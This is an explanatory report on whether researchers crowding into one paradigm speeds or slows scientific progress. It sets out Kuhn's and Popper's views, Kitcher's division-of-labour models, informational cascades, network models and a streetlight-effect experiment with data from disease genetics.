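# Does crowding into one research paradigm speed up or slow down scientific progress?

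## What crowding is and how progress is measured

Crowding means that a large or growing share of a field's researchers work on the same approach or topic. Economists, sociologists and philosophers have argued for decades over whether it helps scientific progress. People who work on the same thing can share instruments, check one another's results and build on them directly, but they can also repeat one another's work and leave other ideas untried. The answer matters to research funders and to young scientists choosing a subject.

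Much of the vocabulary comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science who published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962. In this report, a paradigm is a shared set of methods, assumptions and model results that researchers use to decide which problems to work on and how. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a paradigm supplies both the puzzles and the tools for solving them. Examples include Newtonian dynamics and the wave theory of light.

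### Size, concentration, herding and agreement

People on both sides of the debate often fail to distinguish between a large field, a concentrated field, herding, and agreement on one paradigm. A hypothetical field helps show the differences.

Suppose 40 researchers study a disease, with ten on each of four topics. Ten years later the field has 100 researchers, with 70 on topic A and still ten each on B, C and D. The field is 2.5 times as large and more concentrated, since A's share has gone from 25% to 70%. Either change can happen without the other. If the 60 newcomers had spread out evenly, the field would have reached the same size with 25 people on every topic. If nobody had joined and 18 of the original 40 had moved to A, the split would be 28, 4, 4 and 4, the same shares as in the field of 100. Even with the same shares, though, ten researchers on topic B may well keep a line of work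 going where four cannot.

Two statistics measure concentration. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all topics get equal effort and approaches 1 when one of many topics gets all the effort. With only four topics, its maximum is 0.75. It equals the average gap between topics, comparing each topic with every topic including itself, divided by twice the average topic size. For the split of 70, 10, 10 and 10, that gives 22.5 / (2 × 25) = 0.45. The effective number of topics is the number of equally sized topics that would give the same concentration, calculated as 1 divided by the sum of squared shares. For the same split, it is 1 / (0.7² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.9, so the four-topic field is about as concentrated as a field with two equal topics.

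The Gini coefficient can stay the same while the effective number of topics falls. The original field of 40, split evenly over four topics, has a Gini coefficient of 0 and an effective number of 4. If everyone abandons C and D and splits evenly between A and B, the Gini coefficient over the surviving topics is still 0, but the effective number drops to 2. Both measures also depend on where the analyst draws the line between topics. If A's 70 people in the later field of 100 are divided into seven sub-topics of ten, the same researchers make up ten equal topics.

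Real measurements raise the same difficulties. Physics, mathematics and computer science have all been growing, but *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports that topic diversity has stayed flat in physics and mathematics and declined almost linearly in computer science. It attributes much of the similarity between papers to their format rather than their topics. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) describes papers whose topics have become more similar while the knowledge they cite has stayed as broad or become slightly broader, so a field's output can narrow even when its sources do not. *Translating AI into scientific impact* (2026) measures "epistemic crowding" without using topic labels, as the average distance between a paper and its 50 nearest neighbours in a numerical map of abstracts and citation patterns. Because the number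 of neighbours is fixed, a field that doubles its output will look more crowded even if its spread has not changed.

Growth in a field's size can reduce progress per researcher even without crowding. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) models researchers who either add to knowledge or catch up on what others have added. In one version of the model, which involves no crowding, the speed of advance grows with the square root of the number of researchers. A community four times as large advances only twice as fast because its members spend more time catching up.

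Herding means choosing a topic because others have chosen it, against or without one's own evidence. Imagine that two newcomers to the invented field pick topic A in turn, each because of private evidence in its favour. A third has evidence for B, but sees the two earlier choices, decides that they outweigh it, and picks A. Everyone after that is in the same position, so sixty people end up on topic A although their choices reflect the evidence of only two. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) credits the economist Abhijit Banerjee (1992) with first pointing out this kind of cascade, and distinguishes it from a plain taste for conformity, which can produce much the same pattern. Sixty independent judgements that A is the best bet could also produce it, so a table of who works on what is not enough to identify the cause.

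Agreement on a paradigm is different from concentration on a few topics. In the first half of the eighteenth century, a small group of experimenters all studied electricity without a shared paradigm, and there were almost as many theories of it as important experimenters. After they accepted Benjamin Franklin's theory, they could take the foundations for granted and divide up the problems. A field can therefore share a paradigm and still have a high effective number of topics.

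### Kuhn's case for convergence

Kuhn used the term "normal science" for research based firmly on past achievements that a community accepts as its foundation. *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of his 1962 book, first describes research before a field has such a foundation. Writers on optics before Newton belonged to rival schools, and each writer felt forced to rebuild the field from the ground up. They wrote to answer the other schools as much as to describe nature.

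Early research on electricity shows the gain from sharing a paradigm. Once electricians had Franklin's theory, they stopped restating first principles, and confidence that they were on the right track encouraged them to take on more precise and time-consuming work and build special equipment for it. People who had measured electrical forces with ordinary pan balances had found no simple regularity. Charles Coulomb found one with apparatus made to measure the force between point charges. In Kuhn's account, Coulomb could design it only because physicists already accepted that each particle of electric fluid acts on every other at a distance.

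Kuhn acknowledged that normal science has "drastically restricted vision", and that its practitioners do not normally aim to invent new theories and are often intolerant of other people's. He argued that this restriction lets scientists study problems in depth, which eventually exposes the paradigm's failures. "Anomaly appears only against the background provided by the paradigm," he wrote in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*. For example, Wilhelm Roentgen discovered X-rays in 1895 after noticing, during a routine study of cathode rays, that a screen glowed when it should not have.

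Some of Kuhn's other cases suggest the opposite. Chemists in the 1770s had a standard test for the goodness of air. They mixed two volumes of the gas with one of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water and measured what remained. Ordinary air left one volume. Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier both tried the test on oxygen, got a residue close to one volume, and took the new gas for a form of air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried other proportions and found that four times as much nitric oxide left almost no residue. Nuclear chemists took nearly five years to recognise uranium fission, partly because they were testing for heavy elements. Kuhn still held that science without standard tests is inconceivable. That is surely right, but it leaves open how many people should use the same test.

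### The case for variety

The philosopher Karl Popper replied to Kuhn in Lakatos and Musgrave's volume *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). He agreed that normal science exists but called it "a danger to science". He argued that the normal scientist has been badly taught and accepts a new theory only when a "bandwagon effect" has made it fashionable. Popper was criticizing scientific education as much as making a claim about the speed of discovery.

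Others supplied the claim about speed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend*, Feyerabend held that scientists should build and defend as many alternative theories as possible, because that gives them the best chance of showing an existing theory to be false. Stephen Toulmin, in the same 1970 volume, compared science to evolution: researchers propose many variants and only a few survive into the next generation. If so, a field that proposes few variants has few to select from. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) applies a version of this argument to AI research. It grants that convergence may be what normal science looks like, and that concentration can be efficient. But neither citations nor peer review reliably identifies the line of work that will start the next cycle, and the paper argues that this uncertainty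 is the reason to protect many lines now.

The economist Daron Acemoglu's *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2012) gives a reason to doubt that researchers left to themselves would pursue enough different lines of research. An inventor who improves a current product can sell the improvement at once, while one who improves a future product must wait, and by the time the market arrives somebody else has probably improved on it again. Too much research therefore goes to the line that is already succeeding. For example, until the 2000s nearly all vehicle research went into petrol and other fuel-burning vehicles, though people widely expected a large future market for alternatives. Acemoglu notes that researchers with unusual beliefs or tastes partly correct this by working on the neglected line anyway. The argument concerns firms and patents, so it applies only loosely to universities.

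In *Normal Science*, the philosopher Samuel Schindler defends Kuhn against the charge of dogmatism, arguing that Kuhn's scientists have good reasons for their commitment to a paradigm and that they deal with anomalies pragmatically. If that is right, the two camps disagree less about whether to commit than about how reliably the evidence available in advance can identify the best approach, and what is lost by keeping a few people on the others.

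The historian L. Pearce Williams, also writing in Lakatos and Musgrave, doubted that either side had the evidence. Michael Faraday's published papers from the 1830s look like steady puzzle-solving, but his diary and letters show that he had been testing fundamental hypotheses about matter and force since 1821. Counting the topics of published papers would miss this work.

### Exploration and exploitation

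Outside the philosophy of science, the same trade-off is called exploration versus exploitation. James March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) contrasts the exploration of new possibilities with the exploitation of old certainties. In research, exploration means trying untested approaches, and exploitation means developing the approach that looks best now. March called the returns to exploration "uncertain, distant, and often negative" (quoted in Managing Research Library's *exploration*).

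Suppose a laboratory's usual method solves 5 problems a year, and a new method has a 10% chance of solving 20 a year. Testing the new method takes one year, during which the laboratory solves nothing. Over ten years, keeping the usual method (exploitation) solves 10 × 5 = 50 problems, while testing the new one (exploration) solves 0.1 × (9 × 20) + 0.9 × (9 × 5) = 58.5 on average. Over two years, exploitation solves 10 and exploration averages only 6.5. Even over ten years, a laboratory that explores has a 90% chance of losing a year's work. A researcher on a two-year contract and a funder with a ten-year view can therefore disagree about testing the new method even if both reason correctly.

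### Stand-ins for progress

Nobody can count progress directly, so studies of crowding use proxies. The choice of proxy matters because some rise or fall with crowding for reasons unrelated to discovery.

- Papers measure activity. If two teams on topic A publish the same finding, the count goes up by two, so duplication looks like progress.
- Citations measure attention. A paper on topic A in the invented field has 70 potential readers nearby and a paper on topic B has ten, so equal merit will not earn equal citations.
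- Disruption scores, which use later citations to judge whether a paper displaced its sources, capture a relative kind of novelty: Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited Reference*, found that they show whether it replaced the reference that others cite most.
- Solved problems come closest to what most people mean by progress. But problems differ enormously in size, and a paradigm helps to decide what counts as a problem in the first place, so a field can do well on its own list and miss a question that nobody put there.
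- Performance figures are hard to fake. Scott Alexander's essay *Is Science Slowing Down?* discusses the best-known example, in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues set the number of transistors on a chip, growing by about 35% a year, against the number of researchers who achieved it. Such a figure follows one quantity, usually the one the dominant approach is good at, and a promising rival may score badly on it for years.
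- Economic output covers everything that reaches the market, and leaves out knowledge that has no price or takes decades to pay off. *Below the Surface* (2026) cites Bloom and colleagues' estimate that US research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, about 5% a year. Economists studying such declines estimate λ, an exponent for how much faster ideas arrive when more people work on them, but a national total cannot show whether those people crowded together.

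### Compared with what?

Suppose the invented field solved 20 problems a year with 40 researchers and solves 40 a year with 100. Output per head has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4, and a critic of crowding might blame the 70 people on topic A. But the square-root model predicts that 100 researchers would solve only about 32 problems a year, so the crowded field is doing well by that benchmark. Because the field grew and narrowed at the same time, comparing it with its own past can't show which change did harm, or whether either did.

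If the breakthrough comes from topic C, hindsight also makes it seem obvious that more people should have worked on C, even though B, C and D may have looked equally unpromising at the outset. A policy of backing neglected topics would have moved people from A to all three. Acemoglu notes in a footnote that even several episodes in which more variety would have paid off do not establish that more variety was the better bet beforehand. A finding that a crowded field slowed down, or that a neglected idea turned out to be right, therefore doesn't show whether crowding sped up or slowed down progress unless the outcome is compared with what the same people would have achieved under a different allocation.

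## Formal models of how researchers should divide their effort

A modeller can divide the same researchers among approaches in different ways and work out what each arrangement would have achieved. Historians cannot make this comparison because they can observe only the arrangement that occurred. But the modeller's answer depends on the assumptions, and a small change in them can reverse it.

Much of this work goes back to the philosopher Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He imagined the chemists of the 1780s choosing between Lavoisier's new chemistry and the older phlogiston theory, on which burning bodies release a substance. At first the evidence favours phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49. Then an experiment by Lavoisier reverses the figures, and soon every chemist has changed sides. Each has judged the evidence correctly, but Kitcher called the community badly run because,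 with the evidence so finely balanced, it would have done better to keep people working on both theories throughout.

### Twenty researchers and two approaches

Kitcher modeled the division of effort as a simple choice between two methods for finding the structure of a molecule. Each method has a return function, which gives its chance of success when n people work on it.

For example, suppose twenty researchers can work on either of two approaches. With n people, the stronger approach succeeds with probability 0.6 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) and the weaker with probability 0.3 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ), and the two outcomes are independent. The stronger approach has a 12% chance of success with one person and 54% with ten, but its chance never exceeds 60% however many people work on it.

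A researcher who looks only at the merits will pick the stronger approach. If all twenty do so, the community succeeds with probability 0.593. If seven of them move to the weaker approach, the stronger one's chance of success falls by only 0.026, to 0.567, and the weaker one has a chance of 0.237. Both fail with probability 0.433 × 0.763 = 0.330, so the community succeeds with probability 0.670, the highest that any split can achieve.

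Kitcher solved the general case for return functions of this shape. The best number of people on the stronger method is n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / (2k), where N is the size of the workforce, p₁ and p₂ are the two ceilings, and k measures how quickly a method approaches its ceiling as people are added (0.223 in the example). He simplified the algebra by assuming that the two methods can't both succeed, which shifts the best split in the example slightly, to 12 and 8.

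Splitting effort between the two approaches is better than concentrating it when ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. Splitting is therefore more likely to be better when the community is large, when methods respond quickly to extra people, or when the rivals are about equally promising. In the example, a community of six or fewer should put everyone on the stronger approach, and the seventh researcher is the first who should work on the weaker one. A small field and a large field may therefore need to divide their effort differently even if they face the same choice.

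### Letting ambition do the sorting

Most scientists choose their own approaches, and when Kitcher's chemists each choose the better method, they all choose the same one. He compared them with "ruthless egoists" in a neighbouring country who want only the prize for solving the problem. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize, so each person's chance falls as more people join.

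In the twenty-researcher example, the best split puts 13 people on the stronger approach and 7 on the weaker one. Each person on the weaker approach expects 0.237 / 7 = 0.034 of a prize. One of them would expect 0.574 / 14 = 0.041 as the fourteenth person on the stronger approach, so they move, and one more person follows. At 15 and 5, nobody gains by moving. The community's chance of success is then 0.664, almost as high as at the best split and well above the high-minded chemists' 0.593. Kitcher showed that when methods respond quickly to extra people, the stable split puts people on each method in proportion to its promise.

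Too many self-interested researchers join the stronger approach because of how they share the prize. The fifteenth person to join raises the approach's chance of success by only 0.005 but gets an expected 0.039 of the prize, mostly by reducing the expected shares of the other fourteen.

The same thing can happen between whole research areas. Suppose the example's figures are values, so that one problem is worth 6 and another 3, and n people solve either with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ. The most valuable split of the 20 researchers is 12 and 8, worth 8.08 on average, but if people on the same problem share its reward equally, they settle at 15 and 5, worth 7.81. Hugo Hopenhayn and Francesco Squintani's *On the Direction of Innovation* (2021) extends this kind of problem over time. In their model, competing researchers put too much effort into high-return areas and solve the good problems too soon,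 which leaves a worse stock of open problems than the best plan would. Competition can waste so much that the whole research effort is worth no more than if everyone had worked on the least valuable problem that anybody solves. Researchers crowd into the high-return areas because those areas really are better, not because of fashion.

Scientists also compete under the priority rule, the convention that credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes it first. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explained the rule as a way to allocate scientists among research programmes. He argued that it suits science especially well because a second success at the same goal usually adds little to the first.

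The example supports his claim about the direction. If society valued both successes in full, the best split would be 12 and 8. If only one success is needed, the best split is 13 and 7, with slightly more researchers on the stronger approach. The priority rule also moves researchers toward the stronger approach, since those on the weaker one now get nothing if the stronger one succeeds first, but it moves too many of them. If the first approach to succeed takes all the credit, and each is equally likely to be first when both succeed, the researchers settle at 17 and 3 and the community's chance of success falls to 0.647, which is still higher than 0.593. If credit matched what each person added to the community's chance of success, nobody would want to leave the best split.

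According to *Mechanisms for misallocating scientific credit*, a community can produce more when credit is out of proportion to a project's importance, because fair credit (proportional to importance and split equally among those who succeed) generally leads people to choose the wrong mix of projects. In the example with equal sharing, giving 30% more credit for success on the weaker approach would bring back the two people who left it.

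Others are less confident that credit divides researchers well among projects. Strevens (2013), in *Herding and the quest for credit*, examined how the priority rule could fail to draw researchers away from fashionable, oversubscribed ideas. Heesen, in *The credit incentive to be a maverick*, modelled scientists who trade off impact, the chance of success and speed, and found that communities of credit-maximizers are not particularly effective. We need evidence from real priority races to tell which account is closer to the truth.

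### When an approach needs a critical mass

In the example so far, the first few people on an approach add the most. That isn't true of research that needs a large instrument, a big trial or a shared body of code before anyone gets a result. Suppose the stronger approach has a 0.1 chance of success with fewer than 15 people and a 0.6 chance with 15 or more, while the weaker approach is unchanged.

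| People on the stronger approach | People on the weaker approach | Chance of success, original example | Chance of success, critical mass of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.593 | 0.600 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.664 | 0.681 |
| 13 | 7 | 0.670 | 0.313 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.576 | 0.361 |

The best split is now 15 and 5. The previous best split is the worst in the table because it leaves the stronger approach two people short.

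Ambition is also a less reliable guide here. Nobody wants to move when 15 people work on the stronger approach and 5 on the weaker one, but the same is true when the numbers are reversed. If 13 people start on the stronger approach and 7 on the weaker one, each person on the stronger approach expects less than 0.008 of a prize, so they leave one at a time until only five remain. No single person can then gain by going back. If ten people went back together, each person's expected share would rise from 0.019 of a prize to 0.040.

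Kitcher reached a similar result with a smoother curve, on which a method's chances rise slowly at first, then quickly, then level off once kN people are working on it, where N is the size of the community. If k is below one half, the community should divide, because it has enough people to get the most out of both methods. If k is 1 or more, everyone should work on the better method. For values in between, the best choice depends on how much better one method is than the other. Large communities can get stuck on one method, because one person who switches adds too little to the other method's chances to make switching worthwhile.

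His remedy was to have laboratory directors who can move their whole group to a new method, and he concluded that "a certain amount of local autocracy" can make a community more flexible. He also noted the philosopher Stephen Stich's objection that extra people can do harm. For instance, if a method involves watching sensitive animals, a crowd of observers could disturb them.

### Following other people's choices

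Kitcher's egoists know how promising each method is, an assumption he defended as an idealization. Real researchers have to guess, and they can draw on what others have chosen. Two papers from 1992 independently showed that relying on others' choices can lead to bad outcomes even if everyone reasons perfectly. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, mentioned academics who choose a "hot" topic as one example. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, gave the phenomenon its usual name, "informational cascade".

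Suppose two approaches are equally likely to be the better one, and researchers choose between them in turn. Each has a private piece of evidence that points to the better approach two times in three. They can see what earlier researchers chose but not why. When the evidence is tied, they follow their own private evidence.

The first researcher follows her own evidence. The second also follows his own, because if it disagrees with her choice, the two cancel out. If the first two make the same choice, their choices outweigh the third researcher's evidence, and a cascade begins. If they choose differently, the third is in the same position as the first.

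The first two researchers are both right with probability 4/9, both wrong with probability 1/9, and disagree with probability 4/9, in which case the process restarts. Right herds are therefore four times as common as wrong ones, so one community in five settles on the wrong approach. Adding researchers doesn't help, because only the evidence of the first few affects the outcome. If 100 researchers instead pooled their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in a thousand times.

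Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed that people toss a coin when the evidence is tied. This raises the error rate to two in seven, because later people cannot tell whether an earlier choice came from a coin toss or from real evidence.

Banerjee considered two remedies for herding. One is to stop the first few people from seeing each other's choices, so that their choices reveal their own evidence. The other is to give a bigger reward to whoever chooses the right option first, as in academic research. This reduces herding, but once enough people have chosen an option, others may still join them and give up the chance of the bigger reward.

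Because a cascade rests on little evidence, a small amount of new public evidence can break it. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that when private evidence is right 75% of the time, the chance of being in the right cascade after 1,000 people is 0.81 with no public evidence and 0.98 if ten pieces of evidence become public along the way.

Scientists publish their results, so others can see more than their choice of topic, and a scientific field should be less prone to cascades than the basic model predicts. But scientists seldom publish the hunches and abandoned pilot studies behind that choice. They also take much on trust. Bikhchandani and colleagues pointed out that few physicists can examine the evidence for every major theory, so a theory's adoption may depend on the reputation of its first supporters. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues,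 2021), a later review, concluded that learning from others can either combine information efficiently or block learning completely.

### Sharing results more slowly

Sharing all the evidence at once may prevent cascades that arise because people see choices and not evidence, but the philosopher Kevin Zollman found that it can cause a different problem. His paper *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007) used a model from economics to study how a group of scientists learns from experiments.

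In one model, doctors know that an old treatment works half the time. A new one works either 60% or 40% of the time, and nobody knows which. Each doctor tests the new treatment only while they believe it is better, and shares the results with some or all of the others.

Suppose the new treatment is better, but its first trial has only three successes in ten patients. A result that bad or worse happens about one time in 18. Each success multiplies the odds that the treatment's success rate is 60% rather than 40% by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Three successes and seven failures therefore cut the odds by a factor of about five, and anyone who was less than 83% sure the treatment was better will now drop it.

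If every doctor sees a misleading trial of a new treatment, they may all drop it at once. They then can't discover their mistake, because results from the old treatment provide no evidence about the new one. If only two neighbouring doctors see the trial, the others keep testing the treatment, and their results may correct the mistake.

Zollman found that, in some contexts, a community is more reliable but slower to reach agreement when its members know less about one another's results. He later argued, in a 2010 paper quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, that diversity should last long enough to keep people from discarding theories too quickly, but not so long that it prevents agreement. Either limiting information or starting with people who hold extreme beliefs can achieve this, but doing both is worse than doing either alone because together they "make the diversity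 too stable".

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested this result in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) by varying the model's settings. They found that less communication helps only in a small range of cases where learning is hard because the community is small, each experiment has little data, and the two options are hard to tell apart. Elsewhere, reducing communication mainly slowed the group down.

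In the treatment example, a new treatment that works 60% of the time will look worse than the old one in 17% of trials with ten patients, but in fewer than 2% of trials with 100. So with 100 patients, there are few misleading results for slow communication to guard against. But if the new treatment works only 51% of the time, it will look worse in about 38% of trials even with 100 patients.

This makes Zollman's result hard to use as advice, because a field rarely knows how hard its problem is until it has solved it. The more general point, that a field should not abandon alternatives too early, does not depend on restricting communication. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* compares several ways of keeping researchers working on alternatives and warns that they can also delay agreement on a theory that works.

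### Searching a landscape

The models so far have only two options, but real fields have many, and neighbouring ones are often similar. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) represents a field as a map on which each point is a research approach and its height is how much that approach would contribute to knowledge. Scientists do not know the map at first and learn it by exploring (University of Pennsylvania, *Division of Cognitive Labor* project page). Most of the map is flat, with two hills.

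Weisberg and Muldoon simulated two kinds of scientist exploring a map of research approaches: followers, who prefer approaches that others have already tried, and mavericks, who avoid them. Mavericks did better than followers and also led followers to produce more. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that a mixture of the two is ideal in many areas of research.

J. McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson disputed this in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015). They argued that seeking novelty need not be the best way to search. They also argued that the original paper had not shown any benefit from dividing labour between types of scientist, and identified the errors behind its claim that it had. When they generalised the model to more complex landscapes, they found reason to doubt that learning from other scientists helps much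 there.

How much a field gains from mavericks, who avoid their colleagues' approaches, depends on the shape of the landscape of possible approaches. Nobody knows that shape in advance, which limits what either side can recommend. On a smooth landscape, where similar methods give similar results, a colleague's success is a good reason to try something similar. On a jagged one, where a small change of method can turn a success into a failure, researchers can infer little from that success about nearby approaches. Mavericks can also miss good work by avoiding what others have found. If only ten approaches in a thousand are any good, a maverick who steers away from a promising result gives up a valuable lead.

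### Which assumptions decide the answer

Kitcher began with a choice between rival theories, where the strength of the evidence matters most. Let q₁ be the probability that the favourite is true, q₂ the probability that its rival is true, and p the chance that a true theory overcomes its current problems if enough people work on it. If everyone works on the favourite, the community gains u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false. If researchers divide their effort and settle the dispute, the community gains u₂, which is less than u₁. Dividing is better when p × u₂ is greater than (q₁ − q₂) × u₁.

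When p is 0.5 and the evidence is split 0.51 to 0.49, dividing effort is better as long as u₂ is more than 4% of u₁. When the split is 0.9 to 0.1, u₂ would have to be more than 1.6 times u₁, which is impossible, so everyone should work on the favourite.

The twenty-researcher example also depends heavily on the two approaches being independent. Suppose that both rest on one hypothesis with a 60% chance of being true. If it is false, both approaches fail; if it is true, the stronger one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ and the weaker one with half that probability. Each approach alone has the same chance as before, but the 13–7 split now gives the community only a 0.580 chance of success. The best plan is to put all twenty researchers on the stronger approach, which raises the chance to 0.593. A field can gain nothing by spreading over several topics if they all depend on the same assumption.

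Suppose the researchers in the original example cannot tell which approach is stronger. If they all choose the same one, their average chance of success is 0.445. An even split of 10 and 10 gives 0.660 whichever approach is stronger, only slightly less than the 0.670 they could get if they knew. But if the stronger approach needs a critical mass of 15 researchers, the even split gives only 0.341, while putting 15 on one approach and five on the other gives 0.521 on average, even if they choose the larger group's approach by tossing a coin.

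## Experiments with groups searching for the best answer

In the formal models, researchers respond to incentives exactly as the equations require. Laboratory experiments put real people in a similar position. Because the experimenters hid the best answer themselves, they can count how often a group misses it, which nobody studying actual science can do.

### When a good option ends the search

A promising early result can stop people from looking for a better one. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues studied this problem in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (2024, revised June 2025), using a model, a laboratory game and forty years of genetic research. The streetlight effect is the habit of searching where data make searching easy rather than where the answer most likely is.

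In an example from the paper, five people choose among five projects. Each project is worth 15 with probability 0.2, 6 with probability 0.1 and nothing with probability 0.7. In each of two periods, people choose in turn and can see which projects the others picked, but they learn what those projects are worth only when the period ends. Everyone who picks a project gets its full value, however many others picked it.

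If nobody knows anything at the start, every project is worth 3.6 on average, so the five people lose nothing by spreading out, and they learn more. In the second period they all move to the best project they found. The probability that at least one of them finds a project worth 15 is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67, and each person earns 14.6 on average over the two periods.

Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 6. Someone who tries a different one gives up 6 − 3.6 = 2.4 on average in the first period. In the second period they gain an extra 9 if the new project turns out to be worth 15, which is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 on average. So nobody explores, everyone takes the 6 twice and earns 12, and the group has no chance of finding a 15. The accurate information has lowered each person's earnings by 2.6.

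The problem here is free riding. Nobody is mistaken, whereas people in an informational cascade can all believe in the wrong option. If someone finds a 15, all five can switch to it, so the first explorer would give up 2.4 to bring the group 5 × 1.8 = 9 on average, but would keep only 1.8 of that 9.

The effect occurs only when payoffs are moderately skewed. If great projects are very rare, the group is right to settle for the 6, and if they are common, people will look for them without encouragement.

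Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model in December 2024 with 180 people, mostly students. Groups of five chose among five mountains, each hiding a topaz, a ruby or a diamond. Participants knew that each gem had a 60% chance of being a topaz, 20% a ruby and 20% a diamond, and they knew what each type was worth in that round (1, 6 and 11, for example). In some rounds the experimenters showed everyone what one mountain contained. The following results are from the main version of the game, which 120 people played for 480 rounds.

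| Gem shown at the start | Share of unknown mountains explored | Found a diamond, if there was one | Earnings as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 73% |
| Topaz | 89% | 100% | 75% |
| Ruby | 45% | 46% | 68% |
| Diamond | 3% | 100% | 99% |

Seeing a ruby raised groups' earnings by about 5 euros in the first period but lowered them by 8 euros in the second, compared with groups that saw nothing.

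Some people explored even when a ruby was on show, though the model predicts that nobody would. The quarter of participants who minded risk least were 17 percentage points more likely than the rest to pass up the ruby in the first period. A few people willing to take risks limited the damage, much like Acemoglu's researchers with unusual tastes.

The other 60 participants played versions in which latecomers got nothing. When only the first three people to choose a mountain got paid, showing a ruby still cut exploration by 20 percentage points. The chance of finding a diamond was also about 24 points lower, but with only 90 relevant rounds that could be luck. When only the first person got paid, showing a ruby changed nothing, because everyone else had to choose another mountain to get paid. Kitcher's egoists spread out for a similar reason.

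Science probably lies between the extremes. Hoelzemann and colleagues defend their main version by citing Hill and Stein's estimate that a project that comes second gets about 79% as many citations as the one that came first.

### The same pattern in disease genetics

Scientists looking for the gene behind a disease face a bigger version of the gem game, with more than 19,000 protein-coding genes to choose from. Tangier disease, a rare condition that causes extremely low HDL cholesterol, shows how the search can stall. In 1982 a study found a moderate link to the gene APOA1, and research concentrated there. Scientists did not identify the gene responsible, ABCA1, until 1999. Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, had only weak early leads. Researchers searched more widely and found the cause in 1991, although the two diseases had received a similar number of publications.

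Two cases are weak evidence because an author can choose ones that fit the argument. Hoelzemann and colleagues therefore used DisGeNET, a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease. They counted the top 10% of scores as breakthroughs, the next 30% as medium and the rest as low. They grouped diseases by the highest-scoring gene found before 2000 and compared later results among diseases of the same class, adjusting for the number of publications.

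According to the abstract, diseases with a promising but inferior early target were 16 percentage points less likely to yield a breakthrough than diseases with only weak early targets. The introduction adds that breakthroughs came 2.8 years later. These figures match the results for the 3,355 diseases with more than 25 publications. In the paper's main sample of 4,760 diseases, the differences are 10.5 points and 1.7 years. When the sample includes every disease with more than five publications, the gap in the chance of a breakthrough falls to about 4 points, which could be due to chance. One reason to prefer the stricter samples is that a condition with only a handful of genetic papers may not have a genetic cause to find. Still, the size of the effect depends heavily on which diseases are included.

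Diseases with medium early targets might also differ from the others in ways unrelated to how scientists searched. To address this, the study uses the fact that scientists can study a human gene more cheaply if laboratory mice have a counterpart. Papers on such genes appear 2.6 years earlier on average. How useful these genes are for any given disease is largely an accident of biology. For Tangier disease, 7 of the 27 candidate genes with mouse counterparts were medium, against 2 of 23 for Gardner syndrome. The share of medium genes among those with mouse counterparts can therefore serve as an instrument, meaning something that shifts the early evidence without otherwise affecting the outcome.

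This method gives a much larger effect, with a breakthrough 60 percentage points less likely and delayed by 16 years. But the comparison group includes diseases that already had a breakthrough before 2000, so part of the gap comes from how the groups were defined. The instrument and the outcome also come from the same scores, which is a problem because a disease whose convenient genes mostly have medium scores may have fewer genes left that could score high, whatever scientists do. The mouse evidence supports the direction of the effect much better than its size.

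The evidence that medium discoveries narrowed the search is stronger. After the first medium discovery for a disease, the number of new genes that scientists explored per paper fell by about 24% of the average, with no sign of a decline beforehand. It fell by 35% after a breakthrough, when there was better reason to stop looking. It is less certain that the narrowing delayed breakthroughs. Among diseases that did have a breakthrough by 2019, those with a medium early target waited only 0.7 years longer, a difference that could be due to chance. Some diseases may therefore have had no breakthrough because no strong gene exists for them.

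Competition seems to help, as it did in the laboratory. In the quarter of diseases with the fewest lead scientists, a medium early target lowered the chance of a breakthrough by 16.5 points. In the quarter with the most, the estimate was 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The evidence is weaker than these two estimates suggest, because the second is so imprecise that the true effect could easily be as large as the first, and the estimated delays were almost the same, at 2.5 and 2.3 years.

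Hoelzemann and colleagues recommend public projects that map a whole field evenly, as the Human Genome Project did. They also see value in holding back intermediate results unless they point to a strong lead.

### Does it help to see less of one another's work?

Whether researchers should hold results back is an older dispute. Zollman's simulated doctors could be more reliable when they shared less, and David Lazer and Allan Friedman had reached a similar conclusion in 2007. Their simulated agents searched a rugged landscape, in which many peaks of different heights represented solutions of different quality. Less successful agents copied more successful neighbours. In a well-connected network, good solutions spread fast and all the agents soon settled on the same one, which was often not the best. Sparse networks were slower but kept a wider variety of solutions and did better in the end.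 *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) quotes Lazer and Friedman's conclusion that the better a network spreads information, "the lower the long-run performance of the system".

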